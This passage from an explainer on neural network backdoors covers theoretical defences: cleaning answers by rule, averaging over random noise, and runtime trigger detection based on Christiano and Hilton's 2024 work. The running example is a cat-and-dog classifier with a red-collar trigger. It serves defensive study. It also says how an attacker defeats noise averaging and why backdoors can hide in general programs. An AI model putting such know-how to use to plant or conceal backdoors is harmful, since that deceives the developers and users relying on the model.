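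The guarantees depend on the true labels following a simple rule. One method produces a whole new network that is almost independent of the attacker's choices. It works when the inputs are yes-or-no values, every combination of values is equally likely, and the rule is something such as a small decision tree. Another method cleans one answer at a time. It works when the true answer is close to a weighted sum of the input numbers and the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input.

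The method for weighted sums can greatly magnify small errors. It guarantees an answer within δ of the clean value only if the original network is within δ/(20*n*) of it on most inputs, where *n* is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the network would have to be about 61,000 times as precise as the cleaned answer. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this factor under further assumptions about the noise in the true labels, but it still grows with the size of the input.

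None of these methods would work on the cat-and-dog classifier as it stands, because photographs are not evenly spread over all possible grids of pixels and no simple formula gives the label of one photograph from the labels of others. The 2024 paper also proves that no such method can work for every kind of data. If the labels follow no pattern, the developer can't use the answers for other inputs to work out the answer for the one in question, and might as well train a new network from scratch.

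The guarantees also assume that the attacker cannot influence the true labels. Some of the methods need labelled examples, so these could not come from the dishonest labeller.

A simpler approach is to add random noise to a picture several times and average the network's answers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, this neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. But according to the 2024 paper, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt the answers for all the pictures close to the chosen one, so that their average is also wrong. Slight noise would not hide a red collar, so the network would still answer "dog".

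### Checking each picture as it arrives

A developer who cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to notice when someone triggers one. STRIP tries to do this in practice, and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when it is possible in theory.

In a different game, the attacker chooses an original classifier, and then a random input becomes the trigger. The attacker must produce a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer for the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and must say which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

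If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on the classifiers' VC dimension, *d*, which measures their flexibility as the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender's strategy resembles the voting method of Levine and Feizi. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspicious classifier, trains a new classifier on that sample, and uses it to classify the input in question. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the new classifiers label it differently from the suspicious one. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so at least 80% of the samples include no altered labels. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and *d* is 1,000, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof's argument gives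 an error rate of at most about 1.5%.

The same calculation is discouraging in the red collar example. Collared cats make up about 0.5% of the photographs, so each sample could contain only about 40 pictures, far too few to learn to tell cats from dogs. Zhang and colleagues trained a large network to fit 50,000 random labels, which suggests that *d* is at least in the tens of thousands. But the theorem considers the worst possible attacker, so a particular backdoor such as the collar rule might still be easy to catch.

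Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing time is limited, an efficient defence exists for every class of classifiers that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for programs in general, assuming that one-way functions exist and that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that only its behaviour is visible.

In some cases, defending against a backdoor is much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, each additional test halves the share of inputs that reach a given leaf. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, those inputs must therefore go through a long series of tests in either the original tree or the altered one, which ordinary inputs rarely do. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example,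 at most about 0.1% of inputs can reach a leaf that is 20 or more tests deep. To check an input, the defender only has to run the tree on it once and count the tests.

This check is possible because anyone can follow the steps a decision tree takes to reach its answer. A deep network has no obvious equivalent of a long series of questions. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists even for fairly shallow logical circuits.
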